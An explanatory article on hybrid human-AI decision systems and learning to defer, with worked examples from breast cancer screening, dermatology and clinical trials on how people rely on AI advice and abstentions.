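# Hybrid human-AI systems and learning to defer in healthcare and criminal justice

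## What a hybrid intelligent system is

In a hybrid intelligent system, a person and a machine, or two machines, make a decision together. Researchers propose such systems mainly for fields like medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong decision can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. They hope the pair will be more reliable than either member alone. One way to build such a system is learning to defer, in which a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to an expert. The expert may be a person, a team or a stronger model, and any of these can be wrong.

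In breast cancer screening, for example, a woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of her breasts, and a radiologist decides whether it looks normal or calls for further tests. A clinic could have an AI program read every mammogram alone, or have it decide only the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, compared these two approaches on the same archive of exams from the German national screening programme.

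Either way the program is a classifier, software that sorts each input into one of a set of categories, here "normal" and "suspicious". A false positive occurs when it flags a woman who doesn't have cancer, and a false negative when it clears a woman who does. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. A reader who flags more readily gains sensitivity but loses specificity, so neither figure is much use without the other. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this trade-off. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that clears everybody is 99.5% accurate but finds no cancers.

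At two screening sites that had supplied none of the training data, the program working alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. At those rates, the program would miss 154 of every 1,000 women with cancer and falsely flag 87 of every 1,000 healthy women, while the radiologist would miss 128 and falsely flag 66. For the second version, Leibig and colleagues set two cut-offs on the program's score. The program cleared exams below the lower cut-off and flagged exams above the upper one, and the radiologist's original decision stood for those in between. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's own and specificity 1.0 point higher, which means about 102 missed cancers per 1,000 women with cancer and 56 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

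Without the referral step, the program would have to answer even when the image gave it little information. A program that is less accurate than the radiologist overall may still be more accurate on the exams where it is confident, so dividing the exams between them can improve overall accuracy. It also reduces the radiologist's workload, since the program correctly cleared 63.0% of exams without a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues point out that combining both opinions on every exam would leave the radiologist with as much reading as before.

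These results are retrospective. The radiologists made their decisions during routine screening between 2007 and 2020, and none of them read an exam because a program had referred it. The archive included only cancers that screening had found, so a tumour that both of the programme's readers missed is not counted as an error by the radiologists or the AI. Vara, the vendor, funded the study and employed some of its authors. Such programs also differ in the errors they make. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of sixteen studies in which AI was generally more sensitive than radiologists and slightly less specific. Studies of live screening have since been published, notably the randomised MASAI trial. According to the summary in *TRUST* (2026), AI-supported triage in that trial reduced radiologists' screen reading by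 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate.

### What counts as hybrid

The word "hybrid" has no settled meaning in AI research. In an older computer science usage, a "hybrid intelligent system" is software that combines several AI techniques, such as neural networks and fuzzy logic, with no person involved. The later term "hybrid intelligence" refers to combinations of people and AI, but researchers who use it disagree on whether the combination has to perform better than either does alone and whether people and AI have to learn from each other.

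Kamar (2016), in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, describes systems that combine machine and human intelligence to overcome the shortcomings of existing AI. People may help train the machine, test it, or assist it when needed while it runs. Kamar does not require the combination to reach a particular level of performance. One example, CrowdSynth, classifies images of galaxies by combining automated analysis with volunteers' votes, and it matched the original project's best accuracy with 47% of the workers. Human feedback can improve the machine over time, but a system that never learns from it still qualifies as hybrid under Kamar's description.

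The definition in *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) is much more demanding. People and machines must work on the task collectively, so that what one does depends on the other. They must achieve results that neither could have reached alone, and both must keep learning from each other. The main example is AlphaGo, a program that first learned the board game Go from expert players' moves and later played moves that professionals learned from. The research centre behind Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence* adopted the same criteria because others had used the term so loosely.

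Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, also require goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. They add the condition that the machine should augment human abilities "instead of replacing them". Their definition does not mention learning, but they later say that such a system cannot function without the ability to adapt or learn.

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, use a more permissive definition, which counts any system that draws on both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle. Because people collect the data and debug the models, this includes every AI system that Prakash and Mathewson could find. They object to the mutual-learning condition because it excludes Teachable Machine, a tool that lets users train their own classifier but teaches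 them nothing new in the process. The objection has some force, since *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same condition and still lists Teachable Machine among its seven examples from practice. But the permissive definition would not distinguish between the two versions of Leibig and colleagues' program. Radiologists annotated the images used to train it, so even the version that reads every mammogram alone would count as hybrid.

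The version that refers uncertain exams easily fits Kamar's account. It also produces superior results, at least in simulation, but it doesn't meet the requirement of mutual learning, because the design doesn't feed the radiologist's answers back to the program. Akata and colleagues might also object that the program replaces a reader on most exams.

The definitions differ even more on three everyday examples: a spell checker that uses a fixed method to underline words for a writer, a judge who sees a computed score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a small language model that sends hard questions to a larger one.

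| Definition | Spell checker | Judge with a risk score | Small model calling a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamar | Yes, loosely: the writer overrules wrong flags | Yes: the judge can correct the score | No: no person takes part |
| Dellermann and colleagues | No: the checker never learns from the writer | Only if the pair beats both judge and score, and both learn | No: no person takes part |
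| Akata and colleagues | No: a careful writer could reach the goal alone | Only if the pair achieves what neither could alone, and the system adapts | No: no person takes part |
| Prakash and Mathewson | Yes, if the checker has any machine intelligence | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, because people helped to build both models |

A judge who uses a risk score is hard to classify, because the score's design doesn't show whether judges decide better with it. A definition that requires a hybrid system to outperform its members can therefore classify a system only after an evaluation. It also makes the claim that hybrid systems outperform their members true by definition. Labels also don't reliably reflect how a system is designed. VizWiz, an early application that answers questions about images for people with impaired vision, used the AI's result when the AI was confident and otherwise sent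 the question to online workers. This is effectively deferral, but *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as "human-in-the-loop" AI and reserves "hybrid intelligence" for people and machines that evolve together.

It is clearer to call a system hybrid whenever two parties jointly produce the decision, and to reserve the term complementarity for a team that performs better than its best member would alone. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports an example of complementarity, in which six radiologists graded mammograms with and without an AI's help. On macro-F1, a score that weighs every grade equally and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases, the AI alone reached 52.9% and unaided senior radiologists 51.1%. With the AI, seniors reached 55.0% and mid-level radiologists 56.4%. The sample of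 six readers is small, which may explain why mid-level radiologists oddly scored higher than senior ones.

A small model that calls a larger one falls outside the definitions of Kamar, Dellermann and Akata, which all specify humans. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, nevertheless cite all three papers for a wider usage that covers "either humans and machines or two machines". The structure of the problem supports this usage. Whether the expert is a radiologist or a large language model, a cheaper model answers some questions, the more expensive expert answers the others, and a component called the rejector decides which questions go where. The designer has to balance errors against costs in both cases. Kamar's paper also hints at the wider usage, since in one of its settings a learning program takes advice from a "more experienced agent or human".

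Counting two machines as a hybrid system is only a choice of terminology. Akata and colleagues warn that many results from software-only teams may not carry over to teams that include people, who react differently to unexpected situations and will not always accept orders from a program. A successful hand-over between two models is therefore weak evidence that a hand-over to a doctor or a judge would succeed.

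### Confidence, coverage and two kinds of accuracy

A program that hands over the cases it is unsure of needs a way to measure its uncertainty. Many classifiers attach a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to each answer. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the program is right, so that nine in ten of the answers given a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The match has to hold within the group of cases at issue. Suppose a program gives a confidence of 0.9 to its answer on each of 100 mammograms, 50 of which show dense breast tissue. If it is right on 40 of the dense ones and all 50 of the others, it is calibrated over the hundred but overconfident about women with dense breasts, and it will send too few of their exams to a radiologist.

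Calibration alone also doesn't show which cases to refer. A program that reports 90% confidence on every exam and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to refer one exam rather than another.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without the expert. When coverage is below 100%, the system's accuracy can be measured in two ways. Selective accuracy counts only the cases the model kept, while team accuracy counts all cases, including those the expert decided. In the mammogram study, Leibig and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exam. At the two outside sites, it was 0.951 over all exams and 0.982 over the exams the program kept. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the harder exams, so it does not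 apply to women whose exams went to the radiologist.

Selective and team accuracy can move in opposite directions. In an invented set of 100 scans, 60 are clear and 40 are blurred. The model is right on 57 of the clear scans and 30 of the blurred ones. The expert is right on all 60 clear scans and 28 of the blurred ones.

| Who decides | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
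| Model decides everything | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Model keeps the clear scans, expert takes the blurred | 60% | 57 of 60, or 95% | 57 + 28, or 85% |
| Model keeps the blurred scans, expert takes the clear | 40% | 30 of 40, or 75% | 30 + 60, or 90% |
| Expert decides everything | 0% | none | 88% |

In the second row, the model defers the scans on which it is weakest, which is the arrangement most people would try first. Its selective accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, but team accuracy falls from 87% to 85%, below what either the model or the expert would score alone, because the expert does even worse than the model on blurred scans. Swapping which scans each of them reads gives the highest team accuracy in the table and the lowest selective accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at selective accuracy would choose the wrong arrangement.

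Low confidence is therefore a good reason to defer only when the expert is likely to do better on that case, and to judge this, a system needs information about both itself and the expert. So Rayan and Tewari define the objective of learning to defer as the highest accuracy for the whole team with as few deferrals as possible.

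## Advice, combination and delegation compared

A person and a model can share a decision in three basic ways. In advice, the person decides after seeing the model's output. In combination, a formula merges their answers. In delegation, one of the two decides alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the vast majority of designs for human-AI teams to these three workflows. It places learning to defer under delegation because a rejector assigns each case either to the model or to the expert.

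A dermatologist who checks photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, could work with a model in any of these ways. With advice, she sees the model's prediction with each photograph and makes the diagnosis. With combination, she records her own diagnosis for each photograph, and software merges it with the model's. With delegation, she sees only the photographs that the rejector sends her, and her diagnosis of those is final.

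| | Advice | Combination | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person, in every case | A formula that uses both answers | The model or the expert, as the rejector assigns |
| What each party sees | The person sees the case and the model's output | Neither has to see the other's answer | The expert sees the deferred cases, with or without the model's output |
| Data needed | Cases with known outcomes to train the model, and decisions made with and without advice to find out whether it helps | Cases with known outcomes to train the model, and usually a small sample that the expert has also labelled | Cases with known outcomes and the expert's answers, enough to learn where the expert does better |
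| Expert time | Every case | Every case | Deferred cases only |

Only delegation reduces the number of cases the expert handles. But no expert reviews the cases the model decides, and the model's prediction for a deferred case may go unused.

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) uses different categories, sorting systems by how closely the person and the machine work together. In "human oversight", the machine makes a prediction and the person either accepts it or substitutes their own. This is a narrow form of advice, since an adviser could also offer a probability, a list of possibilities or an extra test result. In "learning to abstain", an orchestrator assigns each case to the person or the machine, and whichever is chosen answers independently. This includes both learning to defer and the older field of learning to reject,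 in which a model declines to answer without taking into account how well the person who takes over will do. In "learning together", the two exchange reasoning and corrections over repeated rounds.

This scheme has no category for combination. It doesn't fit under oversight, because the person has no veto, or under abstention, because both parties answer every case. The category of learning together also overlaps with the others, since a system that gives advice and a system that defers could each learn from the expert's corrections. Dividing systems by who decides is more useful for judging trust, because it shows whose errors affect the patient or defendant and how much of the expert's time the system uses.

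### Merging two answers

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives a formula for combining predictions in the common situation where the model gives a probability for each class but the person gives only a label. The method doesn't ask people to rate their confidence, because they often judge it badly and asking takes time.

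The formula needs two ingredients. One is m(j), the model's calibrated probability that the case belongs to class j. The other is the expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each label to cases of each true class. Its entry c(i | j) is the share of cases truly in class j that the expert labels i. When the expert says i, Bayes' rule gives the combined probability of class j:

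P(j | expert says i) = c(i | j) × m(j) ÷ [sum over all classes k of c(i | k) × m(k)]

Suppose the dermatologist labels 80% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles "melanoma", and the model's probability of melanoma for one photograph is 30%. If she says "melanoma", the weight for melanoma is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for a harmless mole is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The combined probability of melanoma is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. If she says "harmless", the weights are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability of melanoma falls to 9%. If the model's probability were only 5%, her label of "melanoma" would raise it to just 30%, and the combined answer would still be "harmless".

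With these error rates, her label can change the combined answer only when the model's probability lies between about 11% and 82%. Below that range the more probable class is "harmless" whatever she says, and above it "melanoma". The two cut-offs in Leibig and colleagues' screening design follow the same pattern. A clinic that needed only a yes or no could skip her reading outside the range and get identical answers, which would turn the combination into delegation.

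The equivalence does not hold with three or more classes, because the combined answer can then be one that neither the model nor the expert put first, which delegation can never produce. Suppose the model gives 50% to class A, 45% to B and 5% to C, and the expert says C. If she says C for 1% of true As, 30% of true Bs and 70% of true Cs, multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives weights of 0.005, 0.135 and 0.035, so B is the most likely class, at 77%.

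Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on two collections of everyday images that online workers had labelled. On the first, with ten classes, the model was wrong on 6.10% of images, the person on 4.62% and the combination on 2.85%. On the second, which had sixteen classes and images distorted by noise, the error rates were 11.1%, 9.99% and 6.62%. Ten labelled images were enough to fit a combination that beat both the model and the person, because the method starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training data and spreads errors evenly over the other classes. Kerrigan and colleagues contrast this with earlier deferral work on the first collection, which used relatively many human labels.

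The error rate of a combined prediction depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. When Kerrigan and colleagues rescaled a model's probabilities without changing its answers, the combined error rate approached the model's own when the model was overconfident and the person's when it was underconfident.

The formula also assumes that, among cases of the same true class, the expert's label is unrelated to the model's output. If a blurred photograph causes both to err, the formula counts one source of error as two independent pieces of evidence. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two in their two collections, but both consist of everyday images. In medicine, a model trained on doctors' labels may well repeat the doctors' mistakes, which would reduce the gain from combining.

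### Choosing what to show the person who decides

With advice, the person makes the final decision, so the designer can influence the result only through what the person sees. This is usually a single prediction, perhaps with a confidence score. It can also be a prediction set, a list of classes that a statistical procedure makes just long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A dermatologist can see from the length of the list how far the model has narrowed the possibilities. If she may choose only from the list, the design is closer to combination, because the model has already excluded some answers.

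In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ask whether to show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction or a further test, since it costs money and can mislead. Their method, selective disclosure, estimates people's error rate on each kind of case without the information (r₀) and with it (r₁). The value of the information is r₀ − r₁. Suppose a model's prediction lowers dermatologists' error rate from 30% to 18% on blurred photographs but raises it from 4% to 7% on sharp ones. Its value is then 12 percentage points on blurred photographs and −3 on sharp ones, so the system should show it only for the blurred ones. They prove that if a budget limits how often the system can show the information, the best policy is to show it where its value is highest, and never where its value is negative.

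A person can judge a case for the first time only once, either with the information or without it, so the training data need at least two people per case, one in each condition. The estimated value applies to an average member of the group rather than to a particular dermatologist. If the estimates are poor, the policy can do worse than never showing the information, but Giacchetta and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse.

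On benchmark datasets, selective disclosure beat both showing everything and showing nothing. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies comparing their policy with letting participants choose when to see the information. The policy did better or about equally well, depending on the task. Their analysis suggests that participants may have followed the model's prediction less often when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it. If so, a policy can lose part of its benefit even when it picks the right cases.

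In both selective disclosure and deferral, a program inspects each case and chooses what happens next. But under selective disclosure the person still decides every case, so the method saves the cost of obtaining information but not the time the expert spends deciding.

### When a team can beat its best member

Complementarity usually requires the weaker member of a team to be right on some cases where the stronger one is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 cases and an expert on 90. If the expert's 10 errors are all among the model's 15, then even someone who always knew which one to believe would get only 90 right. If the two never err on the same case, that person could get all 100 right.

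Humans and algorithms can make different errors because they have different information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, mention the diagnosis of acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where doctors may consider whether a patient takes blood thinners. The standard nine-variable risk score omits this, so an algorithm trained only on those variables cannot use it. Errors can also differ when both see the same thing, as with the images in Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments.

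In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a test for whether an expert adds anything to a whole family of models. They group cases so that no model in the family can predict the outcome much better by distinguishing between members of the same group. Then they check whether the expert's judgement correlates with the outcome within each group. Where it does, a simple regression on the judgement within that group has a lower squared error than any model in the family, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, apart from a small approximation term. Where it does not, the regression gives the judgement a weight of zero.

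Alur and colleagues found that in a chest X-ray diagnosis task, human judgement improved predictions in groups containing nearly 30% of patients. They could identify these patients in advance, even though physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. Their test doesn't show whether an expert has extra information or makes better use of the same information, but this may not matter to a designer deciding whether to keep the expert.

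*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether teams achieve complementarity by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of −0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation lower than what it was compared with.

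| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
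| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The figure for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero, though it was significantly higher than the figure for decisions. The last two rows show the largest contrast, which Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate with two tasks from a single study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People still improved more over working alone when the AI was the better performer, with an average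 g of +0.74, but the team did worse than the AI alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the negative average mostly reflects how advice performs. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis therefore gives a reason to look for alternatives to advice, but very little evidence that delegation works better than advice.

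*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Most of the studies lacked features that would help people learn to work with the AI, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Those that gave such feedback showed somewhat better team results, although the re-analysis treats the difference as tentative. Doctors and judges often don't find out whether they were right either, so the experiments may be closer to practice in this respect than the criticism suggests.

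*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, screen and code the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the team did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. These findings match the pattern in the earlier meta-analysis, though the systems were newer and almost all the studies were different.

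Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better in the newer data. This is encouraging for delegation, but the researchers call the comparison exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons, and warn that such studies may differ in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. The finding concerns splitting a task into parts, whereas a rejector assigns whole cases to the person or the AI.

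Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few very costly errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate overall. Where the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, and AI advice does well by that standard.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

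People's misuse of advice is only part of the difficulty. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider teams whose members each give a perfectly calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a single answer. They call a rule reliable if the team is never less accurate than its *least* accurate member, whatever the population of cases, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

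Taking a majority vote, averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident all fail this test. An example with 82 invented patients, modeled on the proof, shows how they fail.

| Patients | True state | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Healthy | 90% | 20% | Ill (wrong) |
| 36 | Ill | 90% | 100% | Ill |
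| 1 | Ill | 100% | 20% | Ill |
| 4 | Healthy | 20% | 90% | Ill (wrong) |
| 36 | Ill | 100% | 90% | Ill |
| 1 | Ill | 20% | 100% | Ill |

The model and the doctor are both calibrated. Of the 40 patients to whom the model gives a 90% probability of illness, 36 are ill, and of the 5 to whom it gives 20%, 1 is ill. The doctor's figures are the same. Each makes 5 errors alone, but a team that follows the more confident member makes 8, because the wrong member is more confident on every healthy patient. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same 8 errors. The model's 90% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but none of those to whom the doctor gives 20% are ill.

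A hospital with records of both members' predictions would find that a split between 90% and 20% always means the patient is healthy, and a rule based on that fact would make no errors. The theorem doesn't rule out such a rule, because it covers only rules chosen without knowing how the members' predictions relate to each other and to the truth. Peng and colleagues name learning to defer as one way to acquire this knowledge. A rejector therefore has to learn from records of how the model and the expert each perform on the same kinds of cases.

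Another exception is that one member can safely overrule the other when completely certain; a calibrated 95% isn't enough. A hospital could therefore put the doctor in charge and let the model correct only obvious mistakes. Teams can also succeed if their members err independently. In Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, a majority of independent jurors who are each more often right than wrong is more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can generally ensure that a person and a model err independently.

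The result also applies only to yes-or-no questions and plain accuracy. If the goal is a low squared error, averaging the probabilities is reliable in the sense Peng and colleagues use. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to problems with more than two classes, where prediction sets might offer a way around it. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often real populations resemble the harmful ones. It therefore doesn't show that teams usually fail, only that a team rule needs evidence from the setting where people will use it.

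### What delegation leaves out

Even an excellent rejector can only choose between the model's answer and the expert's. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a small example. Each patient has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The model receives only x₁, which might summarise the patient's vital signs, and the expert receives only x₂, which might come from the patient's spoken history. Together the two features determine which of four equally likely classes the patient belongs to.

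| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | Class 0 | Class 2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | Class 1 | Class 3 |

When the model receives x₁ = 0, it can narrow the answer to class 0 or class 2 but can't distinguish between them, so it is right half the time. An expert who sees x₂ = 0 has to guess between class 0 and class 1 and is also right half the time. A rejector that receives only x₁ cannot determine which prediction is better, so the system's accuracy stays at 50% however it divides the patients.

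Suppose a perfect chooser knew, for each patient, which of the two had guessed correctly. If the guesses are independent, both are wrong for ½ × ½ = ¼ of patients, so the chooser is right for 75%. Pooling the two features gives 100%. No method of choosing between the guesses can match that, because each party provides only its guess and not the information behind it.

Pugnana and colleagues propose an alternative, learning to ask. A selector decides whether a standard model should answer alone or ask the expert for input, which could be a missing feature, a note or a statement of uncertainty. If the expert is asked, an enriched model answers using both the original data and the expert's input. With a limited budget for asking, the best policy is to ask where the input is expected to reduce the error most. Learning to defer is the special case in which the expert supplies a label and the enriched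 model repeats it. In experiments on synthetic and real data, learning to ask did better than learning to defer when the expert's input was richer than a label. Learning to ask amounts to combination applied to selected cases, so it retains much of the saving in expert time. But the model makes every final decision, which may be hard to accept in a court or clinic that wants a person to be accountable for the result.

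The example also assumes that the expert can't see x₁. A doctor who receives a deferred patient can usually read the vital signs as well as take the history. If she can use both, she classifies every deferred patient correctly, so the system can reach 100% accuracy by deferring everyone, but it then saves her no time. The limit matters most when the model relies on something the expert can't interpret, such as a faint pattern across thousands of measurements. The designer could then send the model's output along with each deferred case, but the expert would be receiving advice on those cases and would again have to judge when to believe the model.

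## The argument that deferral makes AI more trustworthy

With deferral, the rejector decides when to believe the model, a judgment otherwise left to the expert. Some medical researchers call deferral a "first-class safety mechanism", a phrase that *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) quotes and then challenges. The argument for trusting such systems has several steps, and good accuracy figures support only some of them.

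### Reliability, trust and reliance

A system is reliable for a task if it usually gets that task right. Trust and reliance describe the people who use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is whether the person then follows an output, checks it or overrides it. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A radiologist may trust a program but not open it because it is slow, or doubt its output but follow it because forty exams are waiting.

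Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation that can't do the task well, and "disuse" for rejecting capable automation. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output, and it leads to misuse. Algorithm aversion, which leads to disuse, is the term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015 for people's habit of avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though much depended on the context.

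*Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's interactions with an AI assistant by the level of trust they had last reported. Users switched to the assistant's answer more often at higher levels of trust, and the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the task. Users over-relied on the assistant most when their trust was very high and under-relied on it most when their trust was low. Correlations between group averages tend to be higher than correlations between individuals, so these figures probably exaggerate how well a person's trust predicts their behavior.

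Trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in most individual cases. If a program is less accurate on blurred scans than on clear ones, a radiologist who trusts it equally on both will rely on it too much for the blurred scans and too little for the clear ones. Lee and See call this low specificity. With deferral, a rejector can send her the blurred scans, so she doesn't have to know where the program is weak. But she or her hospital then needs to know how good the rejector is, because trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the program, rejector and radiologist are together on the task at hand.

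### Five premises

The argument for trusting a deferring system runs as follows:

1. The system can tell which cases the expert would handle better.
2. The expert is as accurate on the cases the system hands over as in the data that trained it.
3. The gain in accuracy survives in real use.
4. People's reliance follows the system's real reliability.
5. Someone can answer for each decision.

Therefore, patients, defendants and the professionals who deal with them have good reason to trust the system's decisions.

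If premise 1 is false, the rejector divides the cases badly. A random division gives an accuracy between the model's and the expert's, and one that tends to send cases to whichever of them is more likely to be wrong can do worse than both. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because medical language models abstained on only 13% of the altered exam questions on which human annotators thought they should.

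A hypothetical clinic shows how much the argument depends on premise 2. Of 1,000 cases, the model keeps 700, gets 679 of them right, and defers the other 300 to an expert. Past records suggest that she will get 270 of those right, so the clinic expects a team accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 92% for the model alone and 93% for the expert alone. But a queue of only hard cases may tire her or change how she reads them. If she gets only 240 right, team accuracy falls to 91.9%, which is worse than either of them working alone. The team is more accurate than the expert alone only if she gets more than 251 of the 300 right, or about 84%.

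Premise 3 matters because most accuracy figures for deferral, including those from Leibig and colleagues, come from archived data. If the gain disappears in a working clinic or court, the figures describe only a simulation. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) addresses part of this problem by estimating how much introducing a deferring system changes accuracy.

A system could satisfy the first three premises and still fail in practice because people override its correct answers or accept its mistakes. A system that fails premise 5 may be highly accurate, but a patient whose tumour it missed has nobody to question, and nobody has a duty to find out what went wrong. She could reasonably withhold her trust for that reason alone.

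If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the system may still be trustworthy. A program that was almost never wrong could deserve trust even with a poor rejector, though for reasons that have little to do with deferral.

### How people respond when a system abstains

Simulations of deferral usually assume that when a model abstains, people decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three separate decisions for each patient.

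Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. One group of clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so their mechanism caught every error, which no real rejector could do. They also withheld a few correct predictions to make the mechanism less perfect. The results cover only the conditions for which the mechanism would withhold a prediction.

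| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients not needing a treatment who got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients needing a treatment who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 treatments patients needed, clinicians missed 42 when the model deferred and 31 when they had no AI. The confidence intervals are wide, and the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

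The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, which might mean that people learn to interpret abstentions correctly, but might also arise because the experienced group contained more physicians and older clinicians.

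*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that deferral moves errors around rather than removing them. That is a fair description when deferral is compared with clinicians working alone. But compared with showing the wrong predictions, deferral did remove errors. Unnecessary treatments fell from 55% to 41%, while missed treatments hardly changed.

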